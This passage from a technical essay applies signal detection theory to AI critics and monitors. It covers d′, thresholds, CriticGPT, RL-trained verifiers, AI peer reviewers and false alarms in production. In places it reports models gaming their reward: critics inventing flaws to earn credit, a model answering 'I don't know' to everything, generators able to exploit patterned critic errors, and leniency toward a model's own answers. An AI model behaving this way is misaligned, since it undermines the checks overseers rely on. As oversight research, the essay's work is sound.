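where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95 with two options, 1.7 with four and 2.3 with ten.

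This lets us compare answering and judging fairly. Suppose a model answers 75% of four-option questions correctly. If it saw one option at a time, half of them correct, and used the same evidence with a neutral threshold, it would judge 80% of them correctly. Scores of 75% at answering and 80% at judging therefore don't show that a model is better at judging than at answering.

Accuracy on open-ended questions cannot be converted to d′ this way, because nobody knows how many wrong answers the model was effectively choosing between. An accuracy of 50% would correspond to a d′ of 0 with one wrong answer, 0.8 with three, and about 2.5 with 99. Any claim that d′ is higher for judging than for open-ended answering therefore depends on the assumed number of wrong answers.

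One alternative is to compare the critic with one that knows only the answers it can produce and guesses on the rest, whose H − F equals its generation skill, p. A signal detection critic with a neutral threshold reaches the same H − F when

d′ = 2z((1 + p)/2)

By this standard, a critic needs a d′ of 0.5 to match its generation skill if it answers 20% of the questions correctly, 1.3 at 50%, 2.6 at 80% and 3.9 at 95%. The required d′ rises faster and faster as generation accuracy approaches 100%, so a critic whose d′ rises linearly with accuracy could start above the required level and end up below it.

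By this standard, Claude Sonnet 4 was much better at critique than at generation on the problems in *Hard2Verify*. Only four of its 72 solutions (6%) were entirely correct, while its H − F for whole solutions was about 0.56. Part of this gap comes from the solutions it judged. More than a third were Claude's own, and these were the easiest for all three generators to fault when they acted as critics. A solution with several wrong steps also gives a critic several chances to flag it. The gap is still large enough to be evidence against a strict rule that a critic knows only what it could work out itself.

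### A test that could settle the question

No study described so far reports d′ against generation skill for both a common set of answers and answers from the critic's equals. A test that did so could follow these steps:

1. Choose questions of varied difficulty with answers that experts or programs can check. Have every critic answer each question many times, without seeing anyone else's answer, to measure its generation skill on exactly these questions.

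2. Build a fixed pool of answers from several generators, weak and strong, from different developers. Take one right and one wrong answer to each question from the same generator, as Luo and colleagues did, so that the critic cannot score well just by noticing which questions are hard.

3. Build a second pool for each critic from its peers, meaning other developers' models with about the same generation skill. This pool moves: a better critic gets answers from better generators. Include the critic's own answers only as a separate condition, since Lu and colleagues found that models are more lenient toward them.

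4. Check the labels. Two people should mark each answer without seeing the other's marks, and a third should settle disagreements. Someone should also recheck a random sample of the critics' apparent false alarms, because mistakes in the key lower d′ most for the best critics.

5. Give every critic the same instructions and the same opportunity to reason. Collect a graded score as well as a verdict, and repeat each judgment several times.

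6. Calculate H, F, d′ and c for each critic on each pool, along with the area under the ROC curve in case the spreads are unequal. Then plot d′ against generation skill, with one curve for the fixed pool and one for the moving pool. Compare critics only within the same band of question difficulty.

The matching in the second step is important because a critic's scores can be misleading when compared across problems. *TMAS* (2026) reports that a model's own critic gave an average score of 0.854 to solutions of problems the model never solved, but only 0.744 to solutions of problems it solved at least once. Higher average scores therefore went with failure across problems. The critic might still have scored right solutions above wrong ones on any given problem, but only matched answers could show this. However, matching leaves out questions that a generator always gets wrong, and those may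 contain the most persuasive mistakes.

Labelling is the most time-consuming part. Annotating 200 solutions for *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours, so 400 proofs of similar difficulty would take over 1,000. Experts also disagree about grades. In Ospanov and colleagues' study of proof grading, two experts gave the same grade out of 7 to only 58% of solutions, though they were within a point of each other on 85%. This is a problem when only a perfect 7 counts as correct, as it did for two of Naik and colleagues' three sets of proofs. Programs with thorough tests, or problems with numerical answers, would take much less time to label.

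### Fixed and moving pools

The two curves can have different shapes. In the made-up example below, the critic's d′ rises by 0.5 with each step up in the critic's skill. It falls by 0.5 with each step up in the generator's skill, because the generator's errors become subtler.

| Critic | Weak generator | Medium generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
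| Strong | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

On a fixed pool with equal numbers of answers from each generator, average d′ rises from 1.0 to 1.5 to 2.0. On the moving pool, where each critic judges a generator of its own strength, it stays at 1.5. Researchers could therefore correctly report either rapid improvement or none, depending on whether they use the fixed pool to measure the critic's capability or the moving pool to measure whether criticism is keeping up with the answers it is needed for.

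There is good evidence that stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch. It comes from the grids of critics and generators in Song and colleagues' and Luo and colleagues' studies, and from Zhou and colleagues' comparison of 15 models. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) examined how much the explanations models give with their answers help in checking those answers. On grade-school maths, explanations from Qwen3 and Llama 4 Maverick were about as useful as those from much smaller models when the answer was right, but much less useful when it was wrong.

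It is less clear whether critics improve fast enough to make up for this. Saunders and colleagues found that they did. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but they still wrote helpful critiques for a larger share of their own flawed summaries. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise for maths but not for common misconceptions, where models of every size judged their own answers with about chance accuracy. Lu and colleagues found that a model's hit rate on its own answers fell as it got better at solving problems. All three studies tested models on their own answers, which change as the models improve, so the results mix the difficulty of the errors with the special problems of self-review.

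Training a model to solve problems does not always make it a better critic, even on a fixed pool of solutions. For the three models in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, this training changed accuracy at judging another model's solutions by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points. Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself is a useful addition to the design above, because it rules out most of the other differences between a weak model and a strong one. However, these models had at most 7 billion parameters, and their accuracy could have changed only because their threshold for accepting a solution shifted.

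### How many answers a test needs

The sampling error of d′ comes from the errors in the two rates. For N wrong and M correct answers, its standard error is approximately

SE = √[ H(1 − H) / (N φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (M φ(z(F))²) ]

With 200 wrong and 200 correct answers, a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, d′ is 2.12. The two terms are

0.09 / (200 × 0.1755²) ≈ 0.0146

0.16 / (200 × 0.2800²) ≈ 0.0102

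so the standard error is √0.0248, or about 0.16. The 95% confidence interval for d′ runs from about 1.8 to 2.4. That is precise enough to tell a good critic from a poor one, but not to rank critics that are close together. Several of the differences in the *Hard2Verify* table would be too small to trust at this sample size.

Comparing two critics is harder because both estimates contain error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.22, and a test of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would take about 860 wrong and 860 correct answers.

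Giving both critics the same answers makes a difference between them easier to detect, since an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading judges from different companies. If the same correlation held separately for wrong and correct answers, about 500 of each would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3. This reduction in sample size applies only to the fixed pool, because critics of different strengths judge different answers on the moving pool. Estimating the moving-pool curve, which matters most for oversight, therefore takes more answers.

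Measuring very accurate critics requires larger samples. With H = 0.99 and F = 0.05, the standard error on 200 answers of each kind is about 0.30, because the critic is expected to miss only two answers, too few to estimate the hit rate precisely. Using harder answers would be a better remedy than adding more easy ones.

Adding answers improves precision more than repeating judgments of the same answers. If a critic's verdicts on the same answer have a correlation of 0.7, eight verdicts on each of 200 answers contain about as much information as one verdict on each of 270. Different answers to the same question also give partly redundant information, so the standard error should come from resampling whole questions, not individual verdicts.

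The number of critics also limits the test. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 among the errors of leading judges, compared with 0.07 between their errors and those of open-weight judges. Ten leading models at the top of the curve would therefore provide far fewer than ten independent checks on whether sensitivity keeps pace with generation skill.

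## Training critics and setting their threshold

A developer who wants a critic to catch more errors can raise its sensitivity (d′) or just make it readier to flag.

### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to train a critic for real code. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, to comment on errors in ChatGPT's code. For most of the training examples, a contractor inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one, and so knew what a good critique should mention. The contractor also checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

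OpenAI then added a search. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted passage of code, so the search repeatedly forces it to quote another passage and comment on it. Each time, the search samples four continuations of every draft and keeps the two that the reward model prefers. Four rounds give 28 candidate critiques, and the search picks the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

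A larger modifier favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Changing the modifier moves the critic along this trade-off without retraining, much as changing the criterion, c, moves a critic along its ROC curve.

Training improved the trade-off between catching bugs and avoiding false claims. For comparison, McAleese and colleagues trained a version of ChatGPT with a similar setup but on ordinary ChatGPT data. On bugs that people had found in real answers, CriticGPT without the search caught more bugs than this version, and a larger share of its claims were true. Adding the search to ordinary ChatGPT made its critiques more thorough, but they never became as precise as CriticGPT's.

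These results can't be converted to d′ because both test sets consisted of code with known bugs. They show how often CriticGPT invents a bug in a faulty program, but not how often it would reject a correct one.

The code was also short, and CriticGPT saw only the user's question and ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI's later reviewer can read the whole repository, and Trębacz and colleagues found that this works much better than showing it only the proposed change. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that code authors inside OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This figure only roughly indicates how many comments are useful, since authors can ignore a valid comment or act on a mistaken one.

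### Reinforcement learning on verdicts

*SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) gives the counts needed to calculate both error rates before and after each stage of training. Its critic reads the record of a coding agent's work and decides whether the agent solved the problem. The critic started as Qwen3-30B, an open-weight reasoning model. In the first stage, GPT-5.5 compared a successful and a failed attempt at the same problem and explained each outcome, and the critic learned to imitate about 10,000 of these analyses. The second stage used reinforcement learning. The critic judged about 109,000 further records and received a reward of +1 for each verdict that agreed with the software tests and −1 otherwise.

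The table gives results for 43,445 records of problems that were not in the training data. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Stage | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| After imitation | 66% | 62% | 33% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 64% | 15% | 1.4 | 0.3 |

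Imitation mostly moved the threshold. The original model flagged only 68 records, so its d′ is very uncertain, and many of its replies contained no usable verdict. Reinforcement learning then more than halved the false-alarm rate and slightly raised the hit rate, so sensitivity must have improved.

Accuracy does not show this difference between the stages. After imitation, the critic could tell failures from successes to some extent, but its accuracy was 66%. A program that approved every record would have scored the same, because about two-thirds of the records were successes.

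The second stage used ten times as many records as the first, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the better method. Hu and Chong have not yet tried reinforcement learning without the imitation stage. All the records came from one agent running one model, and the critic may have learned patterns specific to that agent. The critic's final d′ was about 1.7 and 1.5 on two of the three sources of problems, but only 0.5 on the third.

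### Critics that check other critics

If the reward depends only on the verdict, a critic can earn full credit for rejecting a flawed proof even if it invents the flaw. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) therefore adds a meta-verifier, a second critic that checks whether the problems the first one describes exist. The paper reports that this substantially reduced invented problems. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the same idea to critics of images. Training worked much better when the critic marked each fault with a box on the image instead of describing it in words, presumably because a box is easier to check. It also worked much better when the verdict and the location had separate training objectives.

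*Critique to Verify* (2025) argues that a label of "wrong" also gives a critic little to learn from, because it doesn't explain why the solution fails. Some critics nevertheless learn to find the faulty step without being shown it. *RefCritic* (2025) trained two critics by reinforcement learning without labels for individual steps, and they averaged 68 and 77 on ProcessBench, the set of annotated mathematics solutions. During training, one critic's average critique grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens (words or parts of words), so part of the improvement may come from working longer on each solution.

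*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests what that extra work should be. In 95–100% of the reviews where critics reached the right verdict, they had worked through the problem again. Critics approved wrong answers more often than they invented objections to right ones. On a set of visual puzzles, in at least 89% of the cases where judges accepted a wrong answer, the judge adopted the solver's proposed rule and checked the solver's examples but never tested the rule on the grid that mattered.

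*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) combines a trained critic with a strict voting rule. During training, a meta-verifier rewarded the critic when its analyses of proofs agreed with experts' analyses. The trained critic then reads each proof eight times, and the proof passes only if all eight verdicts are favourable. This system scored 82.1 on a version of F1 and beat GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting. The eight-vote rule lowers the threshold for rejecting a proof, so the score alone doesn't show how much training increased the critic's sensitivity.

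### Training models to know what they know

Training can also target type 2 judgments, which concern whether the model itself is right. In February 2026, *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* introduced a method called ESMA. It makes many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights. Each copy answers trivia questions and, in separate conversations, says whether it knows the answer to each one. The copies earn points as follows:

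| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 2 | 1 |
| Answers wrongly | 0 | 1 |

The method then averages the random changes, giving more weight to those from high-scoring copies, and adds the result to the original model. It repeats this over many generations. Correct answers earn points because, when the researchers rewarded only agreement between the two replies, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every question, which made its claims of ignorance accurate.

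Type 2 d′ rose in every model tested, so the models' claims to know an answer became a better guide to whether they got it right:

| Model | Type 2 d′ before | Type 2 d′ after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 0.95 without this training, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68.

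According to the published rates, before training the 3B Qwen model labeled as known 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, the figures were 71% and 31%. The model used the label much more often, but the label also became a better guide to whether its answer was right, because the gap between the two rates grew from 8 to 40 percentage points.

Before training, the probability the 1.5B model gave to "Yes" already contained some information about whether an answer was correct. The researchers measured the type 2 AUC of this probability, which rose from 0.67 to 0.75 with training. If the signal detection assumptions hold, these values correspond to a d′ of 0.63 before training and 0.96 after. The d′ of the model's yes-or-no replies rose from 0.20 to 0.93, so more than half of that gain came from replies that made better use of information already in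 the probabilities. For the 3B and 7B models, the two estimates of d′ agree closely both before and after training, which suggests that training increased the information itself.

The same experiments give good evidence that calibration and sensitivity need separate training. A method designed to improve calibration cut the 3B model's expected calibration error from 73% to 2%, but raised its type 2 d′ only from 0.29 to 0.41. The researchers argue that their evolutionary method, ESMA, suits self-knowledge because ordinary training can't link replies from separate conversations. But GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, raised the same model's type 2 d′ to 0.87, so ordinary training can also improve sensitivity, though less than ESMA does. On the 1.5B model, ESMA also used about a quarter as much compute as GRPO.

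The gains carried over to other tasks but shrank as the tasks became less like the training questions. On three other sets of English factual questions, the 3B model's type 2 d′ rose by 0.4 to 0.9. On grade-school science questions that require some reasoning, it rose from 0.25 to 0.39. The 1.5B model's type 2 d′ rose by 0.14 to 0.21 in Chinese, Korean and Spanish.

A model could do well on trivia by noticing which topics are obscure. To reduce this possibility, the researchers first taught the 1.5B model facts about invented events, then applied ESMA using only ordinary trivia. Its type 2 d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. This is the best evidence that the training improved the model's access to its own knowledge. The model was not given an answer to review in any of these tests, so it is still unknown whether the training also makes it a better critic.

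### Deriving the best threshold

Even a well-trained critic needs a suitable threshold. The best one depends on p, the share of answers that are wrong, and on the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Suppose an answer gives evidence x. Let f_w(x) be the height of the distribution for wrong answers at that point, and f_c(x) the height for correct ones. The expected cost of flagging the answer is proportional to (1 − p) × f_c(x) × the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of passing it is proportional to p × f_w(x) × the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

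f_w(x) / f_c(x) > β

β = [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The ratio on the left is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the answer is wrong. For bell curves with a spread of 1, centred at −d′/2 and +d′/2, it equals

exp[−(x − d′/2)²/2 + (x + d′/2)²/2] = exp(d′x)

Taking logarithms, the critic should flag when d′x is greater than ln β. The best criterion is therefore

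c = ln β / d′

Suppose 5% of the answers are wrong, d′ is 2, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. Then β is 0.95/0.05 = 19, and c is ln(19)/2, or about 1.47. The next table also gives the values for when a miss is worse than a false alarm.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Errors caught | Flags per 1,000 answers | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.47 | 32% | 22 | 71% |
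| 5 | 0.67 | 63% | 77 | 41% |
| 19 | 0 | 84% | 193 | 22% |
| 100 | −0.83 | 97% | 459 | 11% |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, a critic with a respectable d′ of 2 makes about 40 mistakes per 1,000 answers at the best threshold and 159 at the neutral threshold, c = 0. A program that passed everything would make 50. At this base rate, then, the critic is only slightly better than no critic at its best threshold and much worse at the neutral one. It becomes valuable when a miss is several times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be for a serious security bug.

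The weaker the critic, the further its best threshold is from neutral. If d′ is 1 and everything else stays the same, c should be 2.94, and the critic will catch fewer than 1% of errors. A critic that passes nearly everything may therefore have a threshold that is appropriate for its low sensitivity.

If the critic gives a calibrated probability that an answer is wrong, the rule is simpler. It should flag when that probability is greater than

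cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The critic should flag an answer when the probability that it is wrong exceeds 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, or about 17% if a miss is five times as bad. But the probability must be calibrated for the answers the critic will actually review. If half the answers in training were wrong, the critic will learn to give a 50% probability of error when the evidence favours neither side. If only 5% of the answers it reviews in use are wrong, it should give 5% in that case.

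Hu and Chong's second stage used equal numbers of successes and failures and equal rewards, which makes β equal to 1 and encourages a threshold near zero. At the critic's final hit and false-alarm rates, only about 19% of its flags would be correct if 5% of records were failures.

A reward can also penalize the two mistakes differently. *ReCrit* (2026) trains a model to reconsider its own answers. The model gains 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and 0.6 for keeping a right one, and it loses 1 for making a right answer wrong and 0.1 for leaving a wrong one wrong. Making a right answer wrong therefore scores 1.6 points less than keeping it, and leaving a wrong answer wrong scores 1.1 less than correcting it. If half the answers were wrong and every change to a wrong answer corrected it, β would be about 1.45, which slightly favors leaving answers unchanged. In practice, some changes replace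 one wrong answer with another, so this preference is stronger.

The best threshold changes when a critic's verdicts are used as rewards for training a generator. In a simple model from *Checking the Checkers*, the strength of the training signal is proportional to H − F, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. H − F is greatest at c = 0, whatever the base rate. With a d′ of 2, H − F is 0.68 at c = 0 but only 0.31 at c = 1.47, the best threshold for the reviewer in the example. This helps explain why OpenAI tolerates more false alarms in training than in the reviews its engineers see. But the model assumes that the critic's errors are random, and a generator can learn to exploit errors that follow a pattern.

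The formula is hard to apply. Few developers know the base rate or how harmful each kind of error is, and instructions give only crude control over the threshold, as the earlier tests with ProcessBench and stated risks showed.

### AI peer reviewers

Most statements in a scientific paper are correct, so a reviewer that checks them one by one faces a low base rate of errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a changed sign in an equation to an abstract that contradicted the paper. Twelve AI systems reviewed the altered papers. They also reviewed the originals so that the researchers could count false flags. One was the team's own Skepthical, which combines several models with computer algebra, Python code and the text of cited papers.

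The table gives some of the astrophysics results. The short prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report, and the long one gave detailed instructions for checking a paper.

| System | Planted errors caught | False flags, as a share of all flags on the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 8.7% |
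| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 3.4% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% |

On machine-learning papers, Skepthical caught 76.7% of the errors, and 4.0% of its flags were false. GPT-5.5 with the long prompt caught 81.1%, but 13% of its flags were false. Two small open-weight reviewers caught less than 3% of the errors in either field and had the highest shares of false flags.

The last column, which Zubeldia and colleagues call a false-positive rate, is the share of flags that were false. The false-alarm rate in signal detection theory instead divides false flags by the number of correct statements the system could have flagged. Nobody counted those statements, so these figures can't be used to calculate d′. The false share can also rise while false alarms fall. On the original machine-learning papers, the long prompt cut GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to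 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%.

Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. Mathematics flags made up half of all false flags. However, the team checked them with Skepthical's own mathematics module, so some may have been wrongly marked as false. The method could also favour Skepthical, which had already used the same module to screen its own flags.

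The clearest improvement in sensitivity probably came from making a system run checks. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, caught 28.8% of the astrophysics errors with the short prompt and 61.0% with the long one. On machine-learning papers, the rate rose from 34.4% to 73.3%. The share of false flags fell in both fields, whereas lowering the threshold for flagging errors would normally raise it. In the astrophysics reviews, the agent wrote 21 Python scripts with the long prompt and none with the short one.

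*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) also found that telling models to check helps. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 55 machine-learning manuscripts with 145 planted errors. They caught 12.1% of them with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% with instructions to cross-check numbers, figures and claims.

Alharbi reports no false-alarm rate for these checks, so the improvement may come only from a change of threshold. If the false-alarm rate had risen from 2% to 5%, for example, d′ would have stayed at about 0.9. Other results suggest that the models often made little use of the manuscripts. They gave rejected papers average scores of at least 7 out of 10, while human reviewers gave an average of 3.4, and half of the reviews they wrote from text alone described figures they had not been given.

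### Rare failures in production

False alarms are an even bigger problem when nearly everything under review is acceptable. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes this at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools millions of teachers use. Its AI critics look for failures such as unsafe advice, factual errors and truncated replies, and analysts examine the flags to decide whether the product needs changing. Over six months, the critics raised 140,000 flags in 2.5 million evaluations. A second model re-examined the flags and disagreed with 94% of them. Once, an upgrade to the model behind the factual-accuracy critic cut the pass rate from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not become less accurate.

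The team chose a model for each of 21 critics, rewrote the instructions to reserve a failing verdict for clear and serious problems, and ran many of the critics several times on each case. A case reached the main queue only if every run flagged it. *AdvancedMathBench* uses the opposite rule and rejects a proof if any verdict is unfavourable. Suppose a single run catches 80% of failures and flags 10% of acceptable cases, and three runs make independent mistakes. Requiring all three to flag a case would catch 51% of failures and flag 0.1% of acceptable cases. Requiring only one would catch 99% and flag 27%. Repeated runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real differences would be smaller.

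On 2,482 invented test cases, the changes reduced flags from 4,002 to 88 and raised the number that were right from 24 (0.6%) to 43 (48.9%). Each case was judged by 21 critics, for about 52,000 judgments in all, and the false-alarm rate fell from about 7.6% to 0.09%. If the 43 confirmed failures were the only ones, critics with a 1% false-alarm rate would be right in only about 8% of their flags, even if they caught every failure.

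The number of real failures caught also rose, which stricter thresholds alone could not cause. Better models or clearer instructions may have raised sensitivity. But the team checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand, so the two counts are not strictly comparable. The team also chose the new settings using the same test cases, which probably makes the results look better than they would on new cases.

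To check that the critics had not become too lenient, Rohlfs and colleagues wrote 570 examples of severe and obvious failures. The new versions caught all of them, whereas some of the old versions had missed up to 27% of the examples for their type of failure. Obvious failures lie far above almost any threshold, so this test doesn't measure how many moderate failures the critics now miss. The system records cases where the runs disagreed, so analysts could estimate the number of missed failures by checking a random sample of those cases, along with some that passed on the first run.
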